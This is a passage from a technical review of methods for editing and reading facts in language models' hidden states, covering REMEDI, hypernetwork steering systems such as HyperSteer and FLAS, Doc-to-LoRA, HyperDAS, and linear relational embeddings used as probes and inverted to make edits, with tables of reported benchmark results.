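- Replace the states from "Arizona" up to the second "London Bridge", but hold the second name's states fixed. If the answer becomes "Texas" now, the model gets the fact from the earlier words.
- Make both replacements together, in case neither works alone.

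The third condition matters because a pointer and its address have to match. In another experiment by Prakash and colleagues, changing one end of a lookback had an effect in layers 24 to 31 only if the other end was changed too.

If the name did carry the fact, researchers would still need to test whether it used the same encoding as background knowledge. They could remove the part of the name's state that lies along REMEDI's vector for "is located in Arizona" and measure how much less likely "Arizona" became. They would then do the same for facts the model learned in training, using prompts that don't state them. If the encoding is shared, the probability of the correct answer should fall by a similar amount in both cases, and by much less when they remove random directions. They could also add REMEDI's vector for Texas at the same name and compare its effect with that of the copied state.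 Any additional effect would come from the edit's training.

The test should also use several kinds of question, because a fact from training may itself have more than one encoding. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) identified small sets of parameters in four models whose removal made a model fail on a fact in one task, such as answering an open question, but often left it able to use the fact in another, such as judging whether a statement was true. A direction that matters for facts from both the prompt and training when the model completes a sentence might therefore not matter for either when the model judges whether a sentence is true.

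## Later systems that turn a description into an edit

REMEDI runs a description through the language model and trains only one affine map, which converts the result into an edit. Since 2025, several groups have replaced that map with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is a vector or a set of weights for use inside another network. REMEDI gives an attribute to one entity, for example making the model treat John as an oboe player, while most of the later systems are designed for steering, which gives the model's whole output a theme or style, such as bringing up oboes whatever the user asks. The largest tests on unseen descriptions come from steering research, and they don't measure whether a model attaches a property to the right entity.

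### The AxBench benchmark

Most of the steering scores below come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from short descriptions of concepts, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". The descriptions label patterns in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote training responses that answer ordinary instructions while incorporating the concept.

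To test an edit, the edited model answers new instructions. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so an edit that makes the model repeat "Java" endlessly gets no credit.

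Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and that both beat every steering method. Prompting was a strong baseline because GPT-4o-mini first rewrote each description as an explicit instruction to include the concept. The steering methods in this first comparison needed a separate vector for each concept, so each new description required further work.

### HyperSteer: one vector for each description and prompt

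In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a single hypernetwork to produce the vectors. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the Gemma model with the last layers removed. The version for the two-billion-parameter Gemma has about as many parameters as Gemma itself.

Suppose the description is "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and the user asks how to sort a list of numbers. Gemma processes the user's prompt, and the hypernetwork processes the description. Through attention, the hypernetwork also draws on Gemma's hidden states at layer 20. A small MLP converts the hypernetwork's last state into a vector Δ, which HyperSteer adds to Gemma's states at layer 20, at every token:

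h′ = h + Δ(description, prompt)

The addition is the same as in REMEDI, but Δ is a non-linear function of two texts and changes with each prompt. Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 16,000 descriptions, each with 72 instructions. Like Hernandez and colleagues, they calculated the loss through a frozen language model, but over a whole response instead of one target word.

They also trained a version that reads only the description. It is the closest of their systems to REMEDI because it produces one reusable vector per description, but its map is still non-linear.

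### FLAS: an edit in several steps

FLAS, short for flow-based activation steering, moves a hidden state in small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, use the update

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) · v(h(k), t(k), description)

Here N is the number of steps (usually three), T sets the strength, and t(k) is the progress along the path. If v were a fixed vector for each description, the steps would add up to T times that vector, which is ordinary steering. In FLAS, a small transformer block computes v from the current state, the description and the earlier tokens, so the edit differs from token to token.

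FLAS also works at layer 20. It uses Gemma's first two layers to encode the description, and trains about 98 million parameters for the smaller Gemma model. Jin and colleagues trained it on the AxBench collection of about 16,000 descriptions, after setting aside 500 for testing.

### Results on unseen descriptions

The table gives AxBench scores for descriptions that were in the hypernetworks' training data ("seen") and for new ones ("unseen"). Prompting involves no training, so its two scores differ only because the two sets of descriptions are different.

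| Method | Gemma 2 2B, seen | Gemma 2 2B, unseen | Gemma 2 9B, seen | Gemma 2 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | .731 | .762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | .512 | .373 | .751 | .633 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | .742 | .608 | 1.091 | .934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Sun and colleagues describe HyperSteer as performing on par with prompting, but this is true only for descriptions it had seen. On unseen descriptions, it reached 80% of the prompting score in the smaller model and 86% in the larger one, which is still considerable transfer. Without any examples of the concept, it also outperformed the best earlier steering method, which learns a vector for each concept from examples and scored .509 and .630.

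Both systems did much better with more training descriptions. HyperSteer's score on unseen descriptions rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions. FLAS overtook prompting in the smaller Gemma between 1,900 and 5,500 descriptions and was still improving at 16,000. REMEDI's map learned from a much narrower range of descriptions in CounterFact.

FLAS beats prompting by a wide margin on the smaller Gemma model but by only .022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on their own sample of 100 unseen descriptions and copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so a difference that small could come from the choice of descriptions. The judge's scores may also be biased towards the hypernetworks, because they were trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's responses. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility after finding that HyperSteer scored better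 when they trained it on GPT-4o-mini's responses than on Gemma's.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results for both systems in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a separate evaluation that measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities as well as the presence of the concept. Any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than the better of two prompting methods also caused more side effects overall. In the smaller Gemma model, FLAS raised the concept rating by 1.06 points and prompting raised it by 0.96, but FLAS reduced relevance to the instruction by 0.67 points and prompting reduced it by only 0.11.

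They also gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after training on English. Prompting kept all of its overall gain, while HyperSteer kept 57% and FLAS 43%. HyperSteer's outputs still expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but they were less fluent and less relevant. With FLAS, the concept appeared much less. These results probably understate what the two systems can do, because Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained every method on only 500 concepts.

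None of this shows how well a generated vector would change a fact about an entity. HyperSteer adds its vector at every token, so a vector for "plays the oboe" could make the model mention oboes throughout an answer without saying that John plays one. That answer would still score well on AxBench if it was fluent and relevant. A test for facts would also have to check that the model does not start saying that John's neighbour plays the oboe.

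### Generating weight changes from a document

A second line of work generates changes to a model's weights. One of its systems, Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), handles facts by turning a document into an update that lets the model answer questions about the document without having it in context. The update is a weight edit in this report's terms, though a user can remove it. Its predecessor, Text-to-LoRA, generates the same kind of update but was trained on datasets of tasks, and it did worse at storing documents.

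LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + αBA

The number α scales the update. For example, let α = 1, A be the row (1, 0) and B be the column (0, 2). An input of (3, 1) gives A·(3, 1) = 3, so the update adds (0, 6) to the output. An input of (0, 1) gives zero, so the update adds nothing. REMEDI adds its vector only where the user specifies, whereas a LoRA update applies at every token, by an amount that depends on the input there. A LoRA update can therefore target particular inputs without the user marking them, but it can also affect unrelated text.

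Doc-to-LoRA uses eight such row-and-column pairs in each layer. The frozen model processes the document, and a hypernetwork with 309 million parameters converts the hidden states from each layer into A and B. The update changes the second matrix of the MLP, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. Doc-to-LoRA needs only one pass through the hypernetwork, whereas ROME searches for a new value for every fact.

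In training, Charakorn and colleagues minimised the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the document in its prompt and its predictions with the generated update and no document. The system therefore learns to imitate prompting. On unseen passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, the updated two-billion-parameter Gemma reached 82.5% of the score it had with the passage in the prompt.

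Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, found a similar gap, with a word-overlap score of .755 when the model used the update and .882 when it had the passage in its prompt. On questions the model could answer with the prompt but not with the update, 46% of its wrong answers matched the right answer to a different question about the same passage, compared with 10% for a model with no access to the passage. The update evidently carried much of the passage's content but often failed to connect an answer with the right question. This is a serious weakness for editing entities, because an update from a passage about two musicians could leave the model able to name both instruments but not to match them to the right musicians.

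Generated updates also work more easily for passages about unfamiliar matters than for passages that contradict what the model learned in training. *The Override Gap*, a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues that Derehag summarises, examined contradictory documents and found that a generated update pushes the model towards the new answer by a roughly constant margin, whatever the document. According to *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026), the update therefore fails when the model's preference for the old fact exceeds that margin. REMEDI's vectors, which don't depend on the entity's state either, have the same difficulty. Cheng and colleagues improved accuracy by scaling up the generated update in selected layers.

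Two other studies extend the approach. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) generates LoRA updates from single-sentence facts and reports that transfer to unseen entities and relations improves with scale. But it uses true facts from Wikidata and excludes knowledge editing, so its results don't show that an update can replace an old fact. *Internalizer* (2026) addresses REMEDI's restriction to one model by sharing most of its hypernetwork between language models. Only thin layers at each end are specific to one model. It works with a model of 284 billion parameters, which predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents correctly with the update, about 22 percentage points more than without it. However, the model was given the correct earlier tokens for each prediction, and reproducing a document is easier than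 answering questions about it.

### HyperDAS: finding one attribute of an entity

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these systems to REMEDI in what it edits, since it changes one attribute of one entity in hidden states. It takes a description of a relation, such as "the country of a city", and two prompts, for example "Vienna is in" and another that mentions Paris. A hypernetwork selects a token in each prompt and a 128-dimensional subspace of Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional hidden states. HyperDAS then replaces the part of Vienna's state that lies in this subspace with the corresponding part of Paris's state. If the subspace encodes the country, the model should now place Vienna in France but still give German as its language.

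HyperDAS uses the description only to determine where the country is encoded. It takes the new value from another entity's state, so it can't give Vienna an attribute for which no example exists. It also learned from only 23 descriptions, and the researchers tested it on the same ones.

The RAVEL benchmark measures how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves another attribute unchanged. For cities, HyperDAS scored 70.8% and 93.9% on these two measures. Averaged over both measures and five types of entity, it scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for an earlier method that always edits the last token of the entity's name.

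Sun, Huang and colleagues worried that such a powerful system might insert new information into the model instead of finding what was already there. They hid from the hypernetwork which attribute the prompt asked about, since it could otherwise have scored well by editing only when that attribute matched the description. They also added a training penalty to make it pair each token with only one other, as the test required. Without the penalty, it paired the last token of one entity's name with many tokens in the other prompt, and when the penalty was too strong, it blended many hidden states together. Both versions scored well when such mixtures were allowed but failed when the test forced one-to-one pairs.

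The result is still somewhat concerning, because nearly all of the system's advantage over the earlier method depended on being free to edit at a place where the model doesn't normally keep the attribute. With three-token city names, the best version usually took the attribute from the last token of one name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the other. The model hasn't processed the whole name at that point, so it can't reliably have determined the country. When the researchers pushed the system to treat both prompts alike, it used the last token in both, but its average score fell to 76.9%.

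### What giving up linearity gained

None of these studies compares its system with REMEDI or replaces its hypernetwork with a single affine map while keeping everything else the same. The benefit of non-linearity alone is therefore unknown, but some comparisons within the studies are informative.

HyperSteer gained most from taking the user's prompt into account, which raised its score on unseen descriptions from .373 to .608 in the smaller Gemma. Deepening the hypernetwork from 2 blocks to 20 raised the score only from .549 to .623 in a small test. FLAS scored .837 with one step and 1.015 with three, but even the one-step version is non-linear and adapts to each token.

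Jin and colleagues found that FLAS takes curved paths, and conclude that effective steering requires them. This doesn't follow, because Gemma's next layer receives only the end point, which a single straight addition could also reach. The curve describes how FLAS calculates an edit rather than how Gemma represents a concept. Taking several steps also adds computation, since the same block runs three times. A one-step version with a deeper network would have separated the effect of the curved path from that of the added computation, but the published comparisons don't include one.

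For facts about entities, the most promising change seems to be giving the map the entity's state as a second input, so that it can adjust the edit to the old fact. The map could still be affine.

### What a large generator shows about encoding

A single matrix does not automatically reveal more than a large network about how the model encodes attributes. In GPT-J, an affine map has enough free parameters to send about 4,000 descriptions to any edit vectors, provided that none of their states is a combination of the others, so success on its training descriptions would reveal little. The map is far more constrained on a new description. If the new description's state is halfway between two old ones, its edit must be halfway between their edits. When such edits work, the model's states for descriptions must be arranged in much the same way as the changes that its later layers respond to.

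This is why unseen descriptions matter so much for REMEDI, and why its 95.5% on unseen attribute texts would be more impressive if those texts had differed more from the training data. A hypernetwork has no comparable constraint because it can compute new features of a description that the edited model does not represent in the same form. Its success therefore shows only that the text contains enough information to compute a working edit. With either method, the edited model's later layers still have to turn the edit into the right output, so a success is equally good evidence about those layers.

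Generated edits can also reflect the generator that produced them. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA updates from Doc-to-LoRA and a similar system with updates from ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned updates for different documents pointed in almost unrelated directions, while the generated ones were much more alike. Since both kinds of update store documents in the same sort of model, the resemblance probably comes from the hypernetwork rather than from the way the model encodes facts.

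One remedy is to train the generator on the model's own states. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns which hidden states a model forms in texts that fit a description, such as "Be concise and harmless". To edit a state, it moves the state partway towards random noise using the old description, then back using the new one. Because it is trained to match real states rather than to produce a particular output, it should be less likely to learn an artificially strong signal.

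The same approach could in principle produce the state that a model forms when it reads the name of a real tennis player. But UniSteer's descriptions concern behaviour, style and themes, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues did not test it on facts about entities. They compared it with other steering methods, but not with a prompt that states the concept.

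## Linear relational embeddings: reading an object from a subject, and editing by inversion

REMEDI and most of the later generators use examples to learn which edits produce the right output. A linear relational embedding (LRE) needs no examples of edits. It is an affine map that approximates how a model gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". A user can invert it to find how Davis's state would have to change for the model to output "guitar".

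### Relations as matrices

The idea is older than transformers. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (2000), Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix should approximately give the related concept's vector.

Arithmetic gives a simple example of linear relational embedding. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then adding 3 (with 0 following 9) is a rotation by 108 degrees. This rotation takes the vector for 4, at 144 degrees, to the vector for 7, at 252 degrees. Linear relational embedding found an equivalent arrangement by learning the vectors and matrices together from 70 of the 90 possible facts, and it then completed all 90 correctly. In a test with two family trees, it named both of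 Colin's aunts even when the training data had left out who they were.

In linear relational embeddings, training shaped the vectors so that the matrices would map subjects to objects. GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token, so nothing guarantees that one matrix could map every musician's state to the right instrument.

### Estimating the map from the model's slopes

In August 2023, four months after REMEDI appeared, Hernandez and colleagues looked for such maps in GPT-J. This was a larger group that included Kevin Meng and David Bau, two of the developers of ROME, and it published the study in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They treat everything the model does between the subject's state and the prediction as one function:

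o = F(s, c)

Here, s is the state at the last token of "Miles Davis" at a chosen layer, and c is the rest of the prompt, such as "plays the". The output o is the last-layer state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word.

They approximate F by its slope. For a function of one number, such as x², the value at x = 3 is 9 and the slope is 6, so the line 9 + 6(x − 3) approximates the function near that point. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. For vectors, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, J, which contains the rate of change of every entry of o with respect to every entry of s. Around an example subject with state s₀, the approximation is

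F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀, c) − Js₀)

Hernandez and colleagues calculate this affine map for eight subjects, then average the matrices to get W and the constant terms to get b. For each subject, they begin the prompt with the other seven subjects and their answers, so that the model is more likely to answer with an instrument than with another plausible word.

An approximation like this is accurate near the chosen point for any smooth function, so local accuracy alone is not evidence of anything special about GPT-J. The stronger test is to apply the averaged map to musicians whose states are far from the eight examples, where it will work only if F is close to affine across the whole relation.

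### Why the map needs a scaling factor

The map that Hernandez and colleagues use has one more number:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J, β is 2.25. Hernandez and colleagues introduced β because the slopes at the example subjects are too shallow. They followed a straight line from one subject's state to another's and compared the real change in the output with the change predicted using W. The real change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for countries' capitals. Such a gap arises when the output changes little around each subject but a lot somewhere in between. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the gap to layer normalisation, which rescales states inside the model and makes the size of a change hard to estimate from local slopes.

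If the slope is too shallow, the map can output the wrong word. Suppose b alone gives "guitar" 3 points more than "trumpet", because most of the example musicians play the guitar. Suppose also that Ws for Miles Davis gives "trumpet" 2 points more than "guitar". With β = 1, "guitar" scores 1 point higher. With β = 2.25, the contribution from Ws grows to 4.5 points, and "trumpet" scores 1.5 points higher.

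Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a version in which β also adjusts the constant term. Their map can then be written as

mean F(sᵢ, c) + β · mean Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the example subjects. The first part is the average output for the examples, and only the second depends on the new subject. Without enough scaling, the first part dominates and the map returns much the same object for everyone.

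In GPT-J, the map's top word matched the model's for an average of 43% of subjects with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. With β = 0, the map outputs b for every subject, and its top word still matched the model's for 17%.

### How often the map matches the model

Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with over 10,000 facts. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, such as a company's headquarters. The others concern common sense (the colour of a fruit), language (the past tense of a verb) and social bias (the gender associated with an occupation). They scored the maps only on the facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, about half of the total.

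Faithfulness is the share of these subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. The causality score is the share of edits, each computed by inverting the map, that make the model output the intended object. The table gives averages over 24 trials with different example subjects.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | .88 | .99 |
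| Athlete's sport | 5 | .76 | .94 |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | .59 | .76 |
| Person's occupation | 31 | .49 | .66 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | .06 | .31 |
| Person's father | 968 | .07 | .28 |

In 48% of the relations, the map matched GPT-J for more than 60% of the subjects. The result for capitals is remarkable because a guess among 24 cities would rarely be right, whereas the sports relation has only five possible answers. For CEOs and fathers, the map almost always failed, even though GPT-J had answered all of these questions correctly. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model uses a simple linear scheme for some relations and something more complicated for others.

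This study kept only the model's correct answers, so matching the model also means matching the truth. The two can differ in other studies, and *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies each relation's map to the subjects of other relations, defines faithfulness as accuracy against the true object.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) note in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* that GPT-J gives Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. Some of the "known" fathers in the dataset may also be inferred from the surname.

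Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo 3 7B, a 2025 model, and found that faithfulness still varied widely between relations: .88 for capitals, .95 for sports, .71 for occupations, .07 for fathers and .05 for CEOs. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects on which they measured faithfulness.

They also tested the map for capitals on a harder set of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo named every capital correctly, but the map got only 12 right. Some of its errors were famous cities associated with the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco. For other countries, including Kazakhstan, it repeated the country's name. It was correct for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues had added,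 which appear less often in text. The high score for capitals therefore depends partly on which countries are in the test.

### What the simpler methods show

In GPT-J, the LRE did better than four alternatives in all four groups of relations. One alternative applied the same procedure to the subject's input embedding, before any layer had processed it. That alternative's low faithfulness shows that the LRE depends on facts that early layers add to the subject's state, rather than simply associating words with words.

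Two others, which omitted parts of the map, did poorly. One decoded the subject's state directly, as if it were already the final state. The other first added a fixed vector, the average difference between the output and subject states. This vector can move every musician's state towards instruments in general, but it moves Davis and Cat Stevens by the same amount, so the matrix must help separate trumpet from guitar.

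In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested the opposite omission, keeping W and dropping b. For relations between word forms in GPT-J, such as a noun and its plural, W alone reached 90% faithfulness, compared with 95% for the full map. For facts and word meanings, it reached only 40%, compared with 61%. The constant term b, which carries no information about the individual subject, therefore matters much more for facts and word meanings than for word forms.

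The fourth alternative was a linear regression on the same eight examples. Eight pairs of vectors cannot determine the 16.8 million entries of W, whereas each Jacobian provides an estimate of all of them. The LRE's advantage shows that it uses few examples efficiently, but not that it is the best possible affine map.

This matters for the failures, because a better map might exist for a relation on which the LRE does badly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by training a linear probe on thousands of sentences to reproduce the model's answers to questions such as what tense a sentence is in. The probe agreed closely with both models on tense and truthfulness, but the LRE came close to the probe only on truthfulness.

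Valer and colleagues had to use different prompts for the two methods, and their questions concern whole sentences with a small set of possible answers. A probe for CEOs would be harder to train because most of the objects in the test would be new to it. Still, low faithfulness is stronger evidence against this approximation than against linear encoding. *TensorLens* (2026), which writes a transformer's computation as a linear transformation in a different way, also reports closer approximations than the averaged Jacobian on relations of this kind.

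### Layers, wordings and first tokens

How well the map works depends heavily on which layer the subject state comes from. For the prompt "plays the sport of", the map worked well on subject states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but faithfulness fell steeply after that. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers stop representing facts about the athlete and instead predict "plays", the word after the name.

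They tested this by removing the words between subject and object, so that the prompt listed pairs such as "Roger Federer tennis" and ended with "Lionel Messi". The sport was now the next word, and faithfulness kept rising in the late layers. This fits their explanation, but the test's setup partly accounts for the result. When the prompt ends with the name, the map's input and output are both states at the same token, so a map from a late layer has very little computation left to approximate.

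The original drop may also have occurred because attention had already copied the sport to the end of the prompt. Later changes to the state at "Messi" could then no longer affect the answer, so the Jacobian would be close to zero even if the state still contained the sport.

The wording of the prompt made little difference to faithfulness. Four ways of asking for a capital gave scores between .84 and .87, and three ways of asking for an occupation gave scores between .41 and .46. But Hernandez and colleagues calculated a new map for each wording, so these figures show that the method is stable, not whether a map made with one wording works with another. In a test closer to that question, maps estimated from prompts with examples worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject.

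All these scores compare only the first token of each answer. This hardly matters for most relations, because on average 93% of the objects can be identified from their first token in GPT-J. But the 968 fathers have only 400 distinct first tokens, and the 69 universities have only 37, since many of their names begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match many of those answers without encoding where anyone studied, so GPT-J's faithfulness of .64 for universities probably overstates what the map can do.

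In an extreme case, faithfulness was 1 for the birth and election years of presidents because OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a number, and both the model and the map always output that space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to .74 for birth years and .79 for election years. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which compares faithfulness across four model families, similarly warns that scores rise when the model and the map repeat the same default token.

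### The attribute lens

An LRE can also serve as a probe. Hernandez and colleagues apply the map for one relation to any hidden state and decode the result into words, a method they call the attribute lens. The prompt "Bill Bradley was a" mentions neither sports nor universities, but at the name, the lens for sports gives "basketball" and the lens for universities gives "Princeton". Both are correct for Bradley, a US senator who had been a basketball player.

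They then used the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J output a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. One kind of prompt contained the falsehood twice and left a third statement of it for the model to complete. The other contained it once, followed by an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that GPT-J would otherwise have got right.

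| Prompt | True answer ranked first | True answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, GPT-J's output | .02 | .41 |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | .54 | .71 |
| Instruction to repeat, GPT-J's output | .03 | .25 |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | .63 | .78 |

GPT-J's own scores are low by design, but the lens, applied at the last mention of the subject, recovered the true answer for more than half of the prompts. The state at "England" evidently still contained information about London when the model was about to output "Oslo". This agrees with the later finding that models can retrieve a stated fact from the words that express it without changing the subject's representation much.

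The result doesn't rule out that the name's representation also encoded the false fact. To test that, Hernandez and colleagues would have had to report how often the lens ranked "Oslo" highly. A comparison with other subjects would also help, because a map for a relation with few possible objects will often be right by chance.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea with a Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over a thousand varied prompts and all later positions, so it isn't specific to one relation. It lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to produce at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens gave "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens suits an open-ended search of a model's states, whereas the attribute lens is for answering a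 specific question about an entity.

### Editing by running the map backwards

To make GPT-J output "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues take a second subject, Cat Stevens, for whom the model already outputs "guitar". If the map is accurate, the output states for the two musicians are

o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b

where s′ and o′ belong to Stevens. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes b and leaves o′ − o = βW(s′ − s). Inverting W then gives the change that would turn Davis's state into Stevens's, as far as this relation is concerned. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits needed to be larger than this, so they left out the division by β:

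Δs = W†(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the state at the last token of "Miles Davis" at one layer, and the remaining layers run as usual.

W† is a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts W only along the directions with the largest singular values. A full inverse can greatly amplify small differences. Suppose, for illustration, that states have two entries, W = [2 0; 0 0.01] and o′ − o = (4, 0.1). The full inverse divides the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.01, which gives an edit of (2, 10). The rank-one pseudoinverse inverts only the larger factor, 2, and gives (2, 0).

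The second edit is better, although it is less exact. Multiplying (2, 0) by W gives (4, 0), which is nearly all of the intended change. The full inverse makes the edit about five times as long to produce the remaining 0.1, which could easily be an error in the estimate. Nearly all of the longer edit lies in a direction that barely affects the instrument but may matter for other facts about Davis. Such a long edit may also move the state far from those the model normally forms.

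A real W has 4,096 such factors, called singular values, and Hernandez and colleagues chose how many to keep for each relation. They kept 68 for capitals and 198 for instruments. Edits succeeded more often as they kept more singular values, up to about 256, and then less often. Faithfulness stayed stable beyond that point, because very small singular values do little harm when the map runs forwards.

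The product W†W keeps only the part of a state that lies in the retained directions. If the map were exact, an edit that divides by β would therefore replace that part of Davis's state with the corresponding part of Stevens's and leave the rest unchanged, much as HyperDAS does with the subspace it selects. Without the division, the edit moves Davis's state 2.25 times as far, so it overshoots Stevens's state.

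An edit counts as successful only if the intended object becomes the model's top prediction. This is stricter than REMEDI's efficacy score, which compares only two objects. The scores of .99 for capitals and .94 for sports are therefore impressive, but can't be compared directly with REMEDI's 98.2%.

### Comparison with replacing the whole state

Hernandez and colleagues compared the edit to substituting Stevens's whole state for Davis's. This substitution is a natural upper bound, since an ideal edit would change Davis's state into one that works like Stevens's for this relation. For the relations they plotted by layer, the inverted map did about as well as the substitution, and the performance of the two methods rose and fell together.

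Replacing Davis's state with the output state for "guitar", or with the vector the model uses to score that word, had different effects from the LRE edit. This suggests that the edit doesn't work by inserting the answer directly into Davis's state.

Both the edit and the full replacement became less effective at deeper layers. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to Davis's own attributes leaking from the unedited earlier layers. Hochman and colleagues later found the same obstacle in newer models.

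The published examples of longer text are fluent. After one edit, GPT-J wrote that Google had created Siri and that it was a huge success within Google Maps. After another, it gave "walked", the past tense of the donor verb, as the past tense of "close". But Hernandez and colleagues examined such texts only informally. They didn't measure whether Davis kept his birthplace and profession, so they didn't test whether a low-rank edit is as selective as it should be in theory.

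### Why edits succeed more often than the map predicts

Across the relations, the average causality score was .81 and the average faithfulness was .59. For CEOs, nearly a third of the edits worked even though the map was right only 6% of the time.

One reason is that an edit is a less demanding test of the map. To be faithful, the map has to replace all the remaining layers and still rank the right word first, whereas for an edit it only has to supply a direction, and the model's own non-linear layers then compute the output. Suppose a model outputs "guitar" whenever the first entry of a state is above 3 and "trumpet" otherwise. No affine map can describe that switch accurately, but any edit that raises the entry from 1 to 5 will succeed.

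The edit also starts with more information, because it uses o′, a state from which the model outputs "guitar", while the map must predict the instrument from the subject alone. In addition, b cancels out of the edit formula, so an error in b can lower faithfulness without affecting the edit.

The choice of settings favours the edits too. Hernandez and colleagues selected the layer and rank for each relation to maximise edit success, and they reported faithfulness at those same settings. Faithfulness and edit success were strongly correlated across relations (.84), which they take as a sign that both measure the same underlying structure. But they had also chosen β to make the two scores agree as closely as possible. With β = 1, the correlation was .58. When they chose the layer and rank for faithfulness instead, it was .74.

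A successful edit therefore shows only that W identifies a direction at the subject's name that later layers respond to when they produce the object. Those layers may not compute the object by multiplying by W, because many non-linear functions would respond to the same edit.

The size of the edits is another reason for caution. Since β is above 1, the model's output changes faster than W predicts, so an edit shorter than W†(o′ − o) should be enough, but Hernandez and colleagues found that it worked less well. Leakage from earlier layers could explain this, because the edit would have to outweigh what remains of the old fact. Discarding most of the singular values also removes part of the change. Still, the affine account predicts the direction of a successful edit better than its length.

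For CEOs, the edits alone can't establish that the model uses an affine computation. High faithfulness and successful edits together are much stronger evidence, and capitals have both. One affine map predicts the model's answers for new countries, and edits made with its inverse change those answers almost every time.

### Linear relational concepts

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu used inversion for a different purpose, which was to find one fixed direction for each pair of a relation and an object, such as "located in France". They call this direction a linear relational concept (LRC) and compute it as

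v = average of W†(o − b)

over training prompts whose answer is France. They then rescale v to length 1. To classify a city, they take the dot product of its state with the vector for every country in the data, and choose the country with the largest result.

Because they didn't need the map to output a word, they changed how they estimated it. They averaged the states of all the tokens in an object's name, so that "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton" no longer look alike, and took those states from an earlier layer instead of the last. To change a city's country, they subtracted the vector for its real country and added the vector for the new one at every layer, which prevents later tokens from attending to an unedited version of the name.

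The table gives average results for the relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, except those in which each object has only one subject. An edit counted as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, classification | Llama 2 7B, edits | GPT-J, classification | GPT-J, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | .81 | .78 | .81 | .84 |
| LRC, first token and last layer only | .74 | .78 | .78 | .86 |
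| Trained linear classifier | .73 | .69 | .75 | .76 |
| Average state of the object's subjects | .70 | .55 | .73 | .56 |

The last row is the most useful comparison for understanding inversion. Its direction is the average of the states of French cities, computed without W. This direction classified cities nearly as well as the trained classifier did, but it was far less successful than the LRC as an edit. The model's derivatives evidently contain information, missing from the average state, about which directions affect the output.

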